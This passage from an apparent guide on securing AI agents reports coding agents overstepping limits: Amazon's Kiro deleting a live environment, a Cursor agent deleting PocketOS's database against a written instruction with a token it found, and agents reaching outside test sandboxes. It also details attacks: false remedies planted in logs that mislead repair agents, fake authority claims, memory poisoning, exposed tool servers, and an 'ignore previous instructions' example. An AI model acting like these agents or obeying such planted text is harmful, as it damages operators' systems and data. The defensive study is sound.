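The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not set specific rules for AI agents that prescribe medication by early November 2026. In January it declined to take a position on Utah's pilot, saying the matter was outside its remit. By July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

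In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a law-firm summary, the scale of independence runs from producing a health risk score to acting fully autonomously, such as by prescribing a drug. The agency already considers how far a health professional can independently evaluate a program's output. If an agent prescribes unattended, no professional can evaluate its output before the prescription goes out.

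The FDA is also considering an assessment modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. A device would first be tested for knowledge and safety. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, tests for agents could cover whether the system can safely plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The developer would then have to show that the device works in clinical conditions. The evidence could include past patient data, a trial in which the device runs without affecting care, or a randomised study, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

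The same paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For prescribing agents, this would depend on someone connecting a later injury with the prescription renewal. Under the Utah agreement, Doctronic must report the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but it may never hear about a patient who goes to hospital with bleeding two months after a renewal. A regulator could look for such cases by linking renewals to hospital records, but that would take time and require access to more patient data.

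None of these ideas is binding. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments by 3 November.

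Utah's regulators have instead suspended some rules for particular companies. The state agreed not to enforce certain professional-conduct laws against Doctronic for a year, as long as the company follows its agreement with the state, which either side can end at any time. The waiver also covers physicians whom Doctronic names as prescribers on renewals they did not personally handle. Utah can therefore set the permitted drugs and level of review for one service, and change them as evidence comes in, without first writing a general rule.

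The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the office proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. State slides list later changes to the terms to clarify liability. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford also warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

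One of the pilots that Utah added in October is a prescription renewal service from the company August AI. It will serve only stable adults and will screen them for suicidal thoughts. At first, prescribers will again review refills in advance. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state also signed agreements under which Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health can test AI tools and report their findings, with oversight from outside evaluators.

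## Closing the routes by which attackers reach an agent

Mindgard's researchers manipulated Doctronic's system by typing into its chat window. An attacker can also influence an agent indirectly, by leaving text where the agent will read it later or by tampering with the tools and software it depends on. An operator who has traced these routes can close some of them and limit what an attacker gains from the rest.

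### From inputs to actions

The operator should start by listing everything the agent reads, including documents, messages, tool descriptions, tool results, notes saved from earlier tasks, and images. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harmless-looking image can contain barely visible text, which reaches the model once software converts the image to text. Scanned invoices and referral letters carry this risk.

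Next, the operator marks every item that outsiders can write to. Some are easy to miss, so it helps to send a unique, harmless word through every public form and mailbox and then search for it in everything the agent can read.

The operator then traces which write actions each input can influence, assuming for safety that any text the model has read can influence every later tool call. Suppose outsiders can write to three of the six sources a purchasing agent reads, and the agent has five write tools. An attacker then has 15 combinations of source and action to try. If a separate agent reads those three sources and can only draft replies, three combinations remain. But the purchasing agent still needs the suppliers' prices and dates, so the harness has to check whatever passes between the two agents.

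| What the agent reads | Who else can write to it | What an attacker might achieve | A control and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and support tickets | Anyone who can use the service | A harmful "repair" | Mask users' text; engineers must diagnose faults that depend on it |
| Supplier emails, invoices and catalogues | Suppliers, and anyone who takes over their accounts | A bad order or a payment to the wrong account | Pass on only prices, dates and quantities; a buyer reads messages that don't fit |
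| Patient messages and referral letters | Patients and other clinics | A wrong order or a leaked record | Let a clinician decide what follows from free text; patients wait longer |
| Tool servers | Whoever runs the server, and anyone who can reach an unprotected one | Direct use of the tools, or false results | Require a login and a private network; connecting partners takes longer |
| Software packages | Their maintainers, and anyone who takes over a maintainer's account | Control of the harness | Delay updates; bug fixes also arrive later |
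| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent once saved | Influence over later, unrelated tasks | Store the source with each note; the agent can act on fewer notes |
| Other agents | Anyone who can influence those agents | An instruction that looks internal | Trust a message no more than its least trusted source; more actions need approval |

### False remedies in error logs

Attackers can mislead an agent through logs, even though the operator's own software writes them. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues did this to agents that diagnose faults in online services. Their simulated attacker had no privileged access and no inside knowledge of the service.

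When a request fails, a service often logs part of what the user sent, because engineers may need it to find the cause. The researchers' program sent requests that were bound to fail, each containing a plausible explanation for the errors and a recommended remedy. More than 100 errors in a minute set off an alert, which started the agent. The agent looked for the cause of the errors, found the planted explanation in the logs and usually accepted it.

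The services had no real fault, and each remedy would have made them less secure. One would have had the agent install software from a source the attacker controlled, another revert to a version with a known security flaw, and the third weaken a security setting.

Pasquini and colleagues tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and the three remedies five times, for 180 trials. The agent chose the attacker's remedy in 90% of trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). A language model judged whether the agent's remedy matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. A trial counted as a success once the agent settled on the attacker's remedy, so a person or a rule could still have blocked the change in some deployments.

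The attack worked least often, at 82%, on a hotel-booking service. Outsiders could plant text in that service's telemetry only through the web address of a request, and URL encoding garbled the planted sentence. In a separate test, the agent inspected the services on a schedule instead of responding to an alert, and it still chose the attacker's remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

Human review may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. The agents often filled out the false diagnosis with true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer who recognises the version number may be more likely to believe the rest.

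Ordinary prompt injection never worked. The researchers tried ten standard openings, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, three times each in the set-up that was easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of these runs and ignored it in most of the others. By the rule of three, about 30 failures show only that the success rate is probably below 10%, but that is still far below the 90% for false remedies. Unlike an ordinary injection, which tells the agent to abandon its task, a false remedy appears to help the agent finish it.

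GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, so the 90% rate is a poor guide to the models that operators use in late 2026. GPT-4.1 resisted more often than GPT-4o, and newer models may resist more often still. But GPT-5.6 Sol made high profits in E-Commerce Bench and had a poor record of avoiding fraud, which suggests that a more capable model is not always harder to deceive. Pasquini and colleagues have released their attack tool for testing, so operators can measure the rate for their own agent on a copy of their service.

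Even a low success rate for attacks may not be low enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If an agent accepts a false remedy in one attempt out of 20, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts that repeat the same sentence wouldn't be independent, but an attacker can vary the wording.

### Masking what outsiders write

The same team built a defence called AIOpsShield, which hides outsiders' text from the agent. Before the agent goes live, a program sends a harmless marker through every entry point it can find and searches the telemetry for it to identify where outsiders can write. A language model then drafts a template for each type of log entry, showing which part came from the user.

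When the agent later requests a log, the software replaces the user's text with a neutral label such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 40 errors. Engineers can read the original log.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With the templates in place, none of the attacks succeeded. Pasquini and colleagues also ran an agent three times on each of 12 ordinary fault-finding tasks. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it.

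Those tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither requires the agent to read what a customer typed. Suppose a service crashes whenever a username contains an apostrophe. The masked log would show that User 12 triggers the crash but hide the apostrophe that causes it. If five incidents a month depend on such text and each takes an engineer 30 minutes, masking adds 2.5 hours of work a month, a modest amount for closing the route.

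The defence covers only entry points that the program or the operator has found. A new software release can add log messages with new fields, so the operator should repeat the search after each release. Pasquini and colleagues also recommend checking the templates by hand, because a template that misreads an unusual entry could let planted text through. Masking telemetry does not protect against malicious tools.

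Cloud providers' logs contain a similar mixture. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, separate the fields that the provider determines, such as the network address of a request, from those the client supplies, such as file names. They propose shortening the client's text, marking it clearly as data and never using it to group events. Their prototype groups events using only the provider's fields, but it does not shorten or mark the client's text.

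### Warnings and detection filters

Marking text as data may not be enough. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in security logs and asked GPT-4o mini to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. When the planted text falsely claimed an administrator's authority, the model labelled as harmless 68% of the 120 entries that recorded an attack. Putting each field between tags and telling the model not to follow instructions inside the tags reduced the share to 15%.

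The same precaution helped much less with summaries. Planted text that imitated the end of the log misled the model in 96% of summaries without the precaution and 75% with it. Deleting suspicious phrases as well brought the figure down to 27%. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so these percentages probably don't apply to current ones. But the difference between tasks shows why an operator should test a defence on each task the agent performs.

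In these tests, telling the model outright to ignore its instructions never got it to label an attack harmless. An operator who tests only such commands could conclude that an agent is secure when a false claim of authority would still work.

Some operators instead use a detection filter, a separate program that looks for planted instructions before the agent reads the text. Pasquini and colleagues tested three filters and found that Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 detected none of the false remedies. DataSentinel detected 15%, although its developers had trained it against simulated attackers who adapt to it. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text.

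The researchers had not tailored the false remedies to these filters. An attacker who can test different wordings against a filter should do at least as well. Filters are therefore useful as an inexpensive extra alarm, but they don't justify giving an agent more authority.

### When the outsider's text is the content

Masking customers' text works for fault diagnosis because that text rarely helps to identify the fault. But as Pasquini and colleagues note, an agent that answers questions about web pages would be useless without their text. The same is true of an agent that reads referral letters or supplier emails.

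Operators can adapt the method to routine supplier messages, which mostly contain an order number, a quantity, a price and a date. A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a form, and the ordering agent sees only the form. The harness checks that each field has the right type and length, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for tool output, so an instruction to change a bank account would be rejected if it appeared in the date field.

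A false date or price will fit the form, so the operator still needs price bands, order caps and a list of approved suppliers. Some legitimate messages won't fit. If a company receives 1,000 messages a day, 15% don't fit and a buyer spends two minutes on each of those, the work takes five hours a day. The company could add fields for common exceptions, but each free-text field would give attackers a way to reach the agent again.

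Referral letters are harder because a form can hold a drug name and a dose, but the reason a hospital stopped the drug may appear only in a paragraph of prose. Without that paragraph, an agent could recommend the drug again, but if it reads the paragraph, it could follow an instruction that an attacker planted there.

One compromise is to let an agent summarise the letter but give it no write tools, so a clinician has to enter any order. The summary should link each claim to the passage it came from, because planted text can also make a summary leave something out. If a clinic receives 100 letters a day and a clinician spends two minutes checking each summary against its letter, the checks take more than three hours a day.

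### Deciding the plan before reading

Some designs let an agent use outsiders' text without letting that text determine which actions the agent takes. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model receives the user's request but not the outside text, and writes the plan as a short program. A second model extracts values from the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values against rules before every action.

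Suppose a buyer asks such an agent to order 500 filters from the cheapest approved supplier that can deliver by Friday. The first model writes a program that collects the quotations, compares prices and delivery dates, and places one order. The second model reads the quotations. If a quotation contains an instruction to send a payment elsewhere, the program has no step to carry it out. A rule can also prevent any text in a quotation from changing the account that receives the payment.

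The design limits which actions the agent can take in response to a quotation, but the supplier can still lie about the price or the delivery date.

It also makes the agent less flexible. If a supplier replies that it no longer makes the filter and suggests a replacement, the program has no step for judging the replacement and has to pass the case to a buyer. If this happens in 15 of 100 purchases and takes six minutes each time, the buyer spends 90 minutes on these cases. For routine orders, this extra work may be acceptable in exchange for blocking most planted instructions.

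The design works poorly for fault diagnosis, because an engineer or agent decides what to check next based on what they found in the last log. Pasquini and colleagues similarly argue that defences based on fixed policies or expected behaviour don't transfer easily to open-ended work such as incident response.

A more flexible approach, called information flow control, lets the agent plan as it goes but labels each piece of text with how far to trust its source. Anything derived from the text carries the same label, and the harness blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted text. For example, if an agent took the name of a software source from a customer's failed request, the harness would block it from installing anything from that source.

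Shah and Kathrotia describe two systems of this kind in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). FIDES labels messages, tool arguments and outputs, and can hide sensitive outputs from the model by replacing them with variables. RTBAS uses models to judge which earlier text an action depends on. It blocked all targeted attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, and agents completed only slightly less of their normal work. However, Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker can also target a model that assigns labels, because it must read the untrusted text.

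Labels marking text as untrusted can also spread too far. If every log counts as untrusted because customers can write part of it, every repair depends on untrusted text and needs a person's approval. Masking the customers' part first lets the harness treat the rest as trusted, so a data centre operator could sensibly use both masking and labelling.

### Memory and messages between agents

Planted text can still affect an agent after the task in which the agent first read it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a web agent read one manipulated product page and saved the planted instructions to its memory. It later recalled them on other websites, where they bypassed permission checks. A purchasing agent could similarly save a supplier's false bank details from an email in March and use them for a payment in June, when nobody would connect the payment with the email.

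Many systems merge old notes to save space, which can make this worse because the merged note may keep a claim but lose its source. A customer's suggestion can then look like company policy. Shah and Kathrotia report that this happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of model and memory system. Labelling each note with how much authority its source had eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted.

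The harness should use its own record of which tool returned a text to identify the text's source. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

Labels also limit what an agent can do with its notes. If the harness summarises 30 messages together and one is from an unknown sender, the cautious choice is to treat the whole summary as untrusted. The agent then can't act on the other 29 without approval. Summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately avoids this but requires an extra model call.

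Messages from other agents need the same treatment. If an attacker plants a remedy in a log and a monitoring agent passes it to a repair agent, it looks like an internal recommendation. The repair agent's harness can detect the danger only if the message keeps the log entry's label.

### Tool servers open to the internet

An attacker who can call an agent's tools directly doesn't need to deceive the agent. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server lists its tools and runs them on request, but the standard doesn't require it to check who is asking. Developers generally intend these servers for a single computer or a private network. If one is open to the internet without a login, a stranger can run its tools just as the agent can.

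Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 MCP services reachable from the internet on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase may come from wider coverage. Judging by the names of their tools, 687 of the services in the April count offered control over a computer system, 411 gave access to monitoring data, 41 had healthcare functions and 12 dealt with logistics. About 90 advertised a tool for running commands on the server.

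These figures measure what servers advertise. Censys didn't run any of the tools, and some of the servers may be demonstrations or decoys. One that appeared to expose a company's production passwords was probably a trap for attackers.

Earlier scans looked for servers without basic protection. In January, Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reported a scan that found 1,862 servers with no login. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* counted 1,467 exposed servers, up from 492 in July 2025. Seventy hosts offered a tool for running database queries, and at least three servers had a function for accessing patients' medical records. TrendAI, which sells security products, doesn't say in the report whether the records belonged to real patients. It also found that nearly half of more than 19,000 MCP server programs recommended storing passwords and keys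 in insecure files.

Putting a server on a private network and requiring a login closes attackers' most obvious route to an agent. If this takes an engineer four hours per server, a hospital with 20 servers needs 80 hours, plus some time whenever an outside partner needs access. That is a small amount of work compared with the possible loss of patient records.

A protected server can still contain programming errors. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes a review of about 300 official MCP servers that found vulnerabilities in three widely used projects that connect agents to databases: Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. The problems included missing login requirements and database queries that the server had not checked properly.

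Large organisations made similar mistakes. According to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, Google, JPMorgan, the software firm Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city all corrected the same type of flaw, server-side request forgery (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). This flaw lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. The server may be able to reach internal systems that the attacker can't, so a private network alone doesn't protect those systems.

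An outside server's address can also pass to an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* covers a study by OX Security of 5,095 server addresses in public directories. More than 2% no longer led anywhere, and some of the names were for sale. An attacker who bought one could impersonate the old server to any agent still configured to use it. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping a list of approved servers and removing those it no longer needs, although staff then have to wait for approval of each new tool.

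### Compromised software packages

A harness usually includes third-party code packages. If an attacker gets malicious code into one of them, that code runs with the harness's permissions, whether or not the model reads any planted text. Masking, filters and CaMeL's separation of plans from data can't stop this attack.

This happened in 2026 to LiteLLM, a gateway that many developers use to connect software to language models. Tareq Jammoul, a regional head of TrendAI, told Asharq Al-Awsat that attackers had contaminated a software component to collect keys for remote login, cloud services and other programs. According to TrendAI, a bug in the malicious code crashed some machines, which helped people discover the attack.

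An operator can reduce the risk by fixing the exact version of every software package and waiting before installing a new version. If attackers publish a malicious version and others discover it after two days, a company that waits a week to update won't install it. Waiting a week doesn't help if the malicious code stays hidden for longer than that.

The delay also leaves known security flaws unpatched for a week. Jammoul says AI may in some cases shorten the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks from weeks to hours. A company could therefore delay routine updates but have an engineer check urgent security fixes and install them the same day. At two hours per fix, 20 fixes a year would take 40 hours.

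## Setting permissions, credentials and isolation

Some planted text and malicious code will get past the defences described so far, and an agent can also choose a destructive action with no attacker involved. The harm depends on what the agent's credentials allow. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Amazon and the startup PocketOS both lost live systems to agents that had far more access than their tasks needed.

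### Two deletions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours. Four people gave this account to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon says the incident affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China.

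Employees blamed the agent's freedom to act. One said engineers had let AI agents resolve issues without intervention, and the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual change.

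Both explanations can be true, because the agent chose the deletion and its permissions allowed it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have done the same damage. But neither side gives error rates for agents and people making similar changes, so we can't tell whether engineers would cause such damage as often as agents. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro, so even a low error rate could produce regular incidents.

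Amazon's explanation is the more useful one for other operators, because they can change permissions quickly but can't make a model's judgment dependable. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access. In March 2026, it attributed a different incident to systems that let an engineering team's error have "broader impact than it should have".

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it in a single call to its hosting provider, Railway (Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, posted a 30-hour timeline on X (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). He quoted the agent's explanation that it had guessed the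 deletion would affect only a test environment. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence, but the mistake is plausible.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) adds that the agent used a long-lived token it had found on a developer's machine. A token is a string of characters that proves to a service that the caller has permission. This one gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens with narrower access, according to its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The agent violated a written instruction, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*. Railway eventually restored the data from separate disaster backups, which took about an hour.

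### Separate roles for reading and writing

As the SREGym tests showed, a repair agent mostly reads before it changes anything, so it could do most of its diagnosis without write access. The harness could then pass the proposed change to a second agent that can write only to the affected service. If each handover takes ten seconds, 100 incidents would add about 17 minutes of delay a month.

The most detailed official advice on agents' access is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends giving agents separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them, and setting an expiry date on any authority one agent passes to another.

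An agent with only read access can still do harm. If it can read patient records, it can leak them, and the PocketOS agent read a token that let it delete a database. Before relying on a read-only role, an operator therefore has to remove passwords and tokens from every file, log and setting the agent can read.

The AOI system splits planning, reading and writing between components. The planner never receives raw command output, because another component condenses it first. The writing component can also run a read-only check before it makes a change.

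Yang and colleagues compared AOI with other designs, running each on GPT-4o mini with one attempt per task. AOI succeeded on 58.1% of the 86 AIOpsLab tasks, compared with 43.0% for Stratus and 14.7% for a basic agent. On the 13 tasks that required a repair, AOI succeeded on seven, Stratus on three and the basic agent on one. The researchers argue that the restrictions helped by making the agent gather evidence before changing anything, while Stratus sometimes attempted a repair too early and made the fault worse.

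The result is encouraging, but AOI also manages its memory differently, which may explain part of the gain. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the basic agent completed ten of the 13 repairs, more than AOI did with the weaker model. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much separate roles would help an agent built on a strong model.

### An identity for each agent

An agent that uses an engineer's login gets all of that engineer's permissions, and the logs record its actions under the engineer's name. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. The operator keeps a register of approved agents and denies access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

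Separate identities also make it easier to stop one agent. If 50 agents share a login, an operator who suspects a problem with one of them has to cut off all 50 or leave that one running. Setting up 50 identities at 30 minutes each takes 25 hours, and a ten-minute review of each one every quarter adds about 33 hours a year.

An agent with its own identity can still misuse its permissions on someone else's behalf, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. In one of the guidance's examples, an employee outside the IT department asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee has no right to delete them.

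The harness can prevent this by allowing an action only if both the agent and the person asking have permission. A hospital receptionist could use an agent to book an appointment but not to prepare a drug order, even if the same agent prepares orders for physicians. The rule would also block some legitimate work. A nurse who passes on a doctor's spoken order, for example, would have to ask the doctor to enter it. When an alert starts the agent, nobody has asked for anything, so the operator has to decide in advance which actions each type of alert permits.

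An agent with a genuine identity can still behave improperly. In another of the guidance's examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent performed every action. The agent should therefore have no way to edit its logs, and an investigator needs a record of what led to each action as well as who performed it.

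### Credentials that expire

The token in the PocketOS case was dangerous because it lasted a long time and covered everything. The Five Eyes agencies recommend replacing such tokens with credentials that expire when a task ends and cover only the resources and operations the task needs.

Suppose a repair agent looks after 200 services and makes 20 repairs a day. If it holds a permanent token for all of them, anyone who steals the token can attack any of the services at any time, which amounts to 4,800 service-hours of exposure a day. If the harness instead issues a credential for each repair that covers one service and expires after 15 minutes, the 20 repairs create five service-hours of exposure a day, about a thousandth as much.

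Most of that reduction comes from limiting each token to one service. Expiry alone would not have saved PocketOS if the agent had held a fresh token for the whole account, because nine seconds is much shorter than any practical expiry time. An operator who can fix only one of the two should therefore narrow the token's scope.

The harness should also recheck permissions at every call. The guidance describes a customer support agent that relies on permissions granted at start-up, so an attacker who later compromises one of its components can use those permissions to reach customers' accounts. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, a task with 50 calls takes one second longer.

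The larger drawback is that the agent depends on the service that issues credentials. If that service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, about seven of the 7,300 repairs a year will have to wait for an engineer. The real number could be higher, because a large outage may take down the issuing service just when many other services need repair. Engineers therefore need emergency credentials that the agent can't reach. Some credentials will also expire before the task is finished, and stopping a database change halfway can be worse than letting it finish. In such cases the harness can renew the credential if it first confirms that the task is still the approved one.

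### Backups and networks beyond the agent's reach

PocketOS recovered because Railway kept a second set of backups on different storage. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, but an operator still needs a backup that survives if an agent bypasses this safeguard.

Neither the agent's credentials nor any others it could obtain should let it delete or overwrite backups. In practice, this means keeping backups in a separate account with separate administrators, on storage that blocks deletions until a set date. A separate system should make the copies, so that the agent never has to log in to the backup account.

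Thirty full daily copies of a two-terabyte database take up 60 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, that costs $1,200 a month. If 2% of the data changes each day, storing one full copy plus the daily changes costs about $63 a month. Restoring from a daily backup can still lose up to a day's bookings, orders or clinical notes. Storage that blocks deletions also makes it harder to erase a patient's record when the law requires it.

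Network access needs similar limits. By default, a program on a server can often contact any address on the internet, which lets a hijacked agent download malicious software or send data out. The operator can block every connection except those to approved addresses. The block has to be enforced outside the agent's machine, because an agent with full control of the machine could switch off a block running locally.

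An agent limited to approved network addresses can still leak data through them. If it may contact the company's mail server, it can send patient records to anyone with an email address, unless the server restricts recipients. Similarly, an agent allowed to download packages from a public code repository could also publish data there.

Blocking unlisted addresses slows unusual repairs. If four of 100 monthly incidents need a file from an unlisted site and an engineer takes 30 minutes to approve each one, users face two more hours of disruption a month. Keeping checked copies of common packages inside the network avoids most of these delays, though someone has to keep the copies up to date.

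OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had reached outside systems from supposedly isolated test environments. Operators should therefore expect any barrier to fail at some point and have another in place to limit the damage.

Suppose a network block and a narrow credential each fail to stop a harmful action 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if one in ten of the network block's failures has a cause that also defeats the credential, both fail about once in 900 attempts. This could happen when one administrator account controls both barriers, because anyone who takes over the account can remove them. Having different administrators for each barrier slows routine changes, but it is probably a better use of effort than adding a third barrier controlled by the same account.

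### Requests from a short list

Permissions usually control which systems an agent can reach, and a typed action interface also limits what it can request. The agent can only request one of a few operations, each with fixed fields, and has no command line. A separate program checks each request and carries it out.

Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, built such an interface for services made up of many small programs. It has seven operations:

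- restart a service
- drain traffic away from it
- restore its traffic
- cut off an unstable dependency
- limit the rate of requests
- add or remove capacity
- return to an earlier configuration

When a service fails, ordinary software uses recent traffic to work out which services depend on it and which ones the agent may touch. One agent diagnoses the fault and a second writes a plan using the seven operations. The validator checks that the plan stays within the permitted services, doesn't conflict with other repairs and contains nothing irreversible. If it rejects the plan, it returns the reason and the agent can try again, up to three times. A third agent can review the plan before the validator's software carries it out.

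Limiting the group matters because services depend heavily on one another. In traces from the Chinese company Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and as many as 177.

Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. The table gives the share of incidents in which the agent made a harmful repair, first in a simulation and then on a running copy of a social network with ten services.

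| What the agent could use | Simulation, 100 incidents each | Running copy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted commands | 77% | 27 of 30 |
| The seven operations | 24% | 0 of 30 |
| The seven operations and a reviewing agent | 4% | 0 of 50 |

The agent still did harm in 24% of simulated incidents when limited to the seven operations, because the simulation deliberately assumed that damage would spread widely. A permitted operation can also be the wrong one, since restarting a busy service can disrupt everything that depends on it. The clean results on the running copy come from small samples. Only 30 incidents were run without a reviewing agent, so the true harm rate for that setup could still be as high as 12%. All the agents used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and newer models might do less damage with unrestricted commands.

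The study doesn't report how often the agent completed the repair. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score for avoiding harm, so an operator should measure harm and success together. AOI's published success rates come without a comparable measure of harm.

In the study, services that receive traffic directly from users recovered in 73 seconds with the agent and 75 seconds with Kubernetes' automatic restart. Other services took about 23 seconds with the agent instead of ten, because the models needed 13 seconds to diagnose the fault and to write and review the plan. An operator could let the automatic restart try first and call the agent only if that fails.

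The seven operations could undo a recent change to a port number, but they couldn't correct a port that had been wrong from the start or fix the mismatched key in InfraBench's Pelican task. Operators can add more operations if they specify what each one affects and how to reverse or offset it. AOI's list of approved commands is more flexible, but a command on the list can still do damage if the agent gives it the wrong target.

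If the seven operations cover 80 of 100 incidents a month and an engineer spends 30 minutes on each of the other 20, those 20 take ten hours a month. A new operation that covers five of them would save 2.5 hours a month. If it takes 40 hours to build and test, the time saved would equal the time spent after 16 months. The work would be worthwhile sooner if the faster repairs also prevented costly downtime.

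The interface must also represent the system accurately. Bindschaedler's software infers dependencies from sampled traffic, and it detected only 46% of the connections when it sampled half of the requests. It could then approve a restart without identifying which other services would fail. The design also assumes an honest agent and correct telemetry. A hijacked agent couldn't delete a database through this interface, but it could restart healthy services or throttle their traffic, so the validator needs to limit how often it accepts such requests.

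The same approach suits prescribing and purchasing. An agent that renews prescriptions could use an operation that accepts only the existing prescription's number and the length of the renewal. Because the operation has no field for the dose, neither a misread patient weight nor a jailbreak could change the dose through that operation. A purchasing operation could accept a supplier's number from the approved list but no bank details, which the payment system would look up itself.

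### Containment before efficiency

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest that organisations consider whether a simpler tool would suffice or whether they could drop the task.

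Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* welcomed the advice as the first multi-government security guidance specifically for AI agents. Forrester has an interest in the advice's success, because the article promotes the firm's own framework for applying it.

The limit to low-risk tasks is more practical if it means that containment has to lower a task's risk before an agent takes it on. Taken literally, it would rule out renewing blood thinners and repairing a service that a hospital relies on. Even with the practical reading, the guidance is hard to apply because it makes more than 100 recommendations with little indication of which matter most. It recommends filters for prompt injection, for example, but these caught few of the false remedies planted in logs. For an operator with only a few engineers, the PocketOS case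 suggests starting with access tokens that have narrow permissions and backups that are stored separately.

The agencies give no figures for the efficiency they ask organisations to give up. If their safeguards lengthened each of 1,000 repairs a year by one minute, they would add about 17 hours of disruption. Preventing one 30-hour outage like PocketOS's would save more time than that, but preventing one 13-hour outage like Amazon's would save less. This comparison leaves out lost data, which can matter more than lost time.

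Safeguards that rely on people can also weaken security if they slow the response to an attack. In separate advice later in May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warned that attackers were using AI to work faster and at greater scale, and that relying heavily on manual processes makes it hard to prioritise risks. Once engineers have set up narrow credentials, network blocks and typed interfaces, software can enforce them in a fraction of a second.

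## Making an agent's actions reversible

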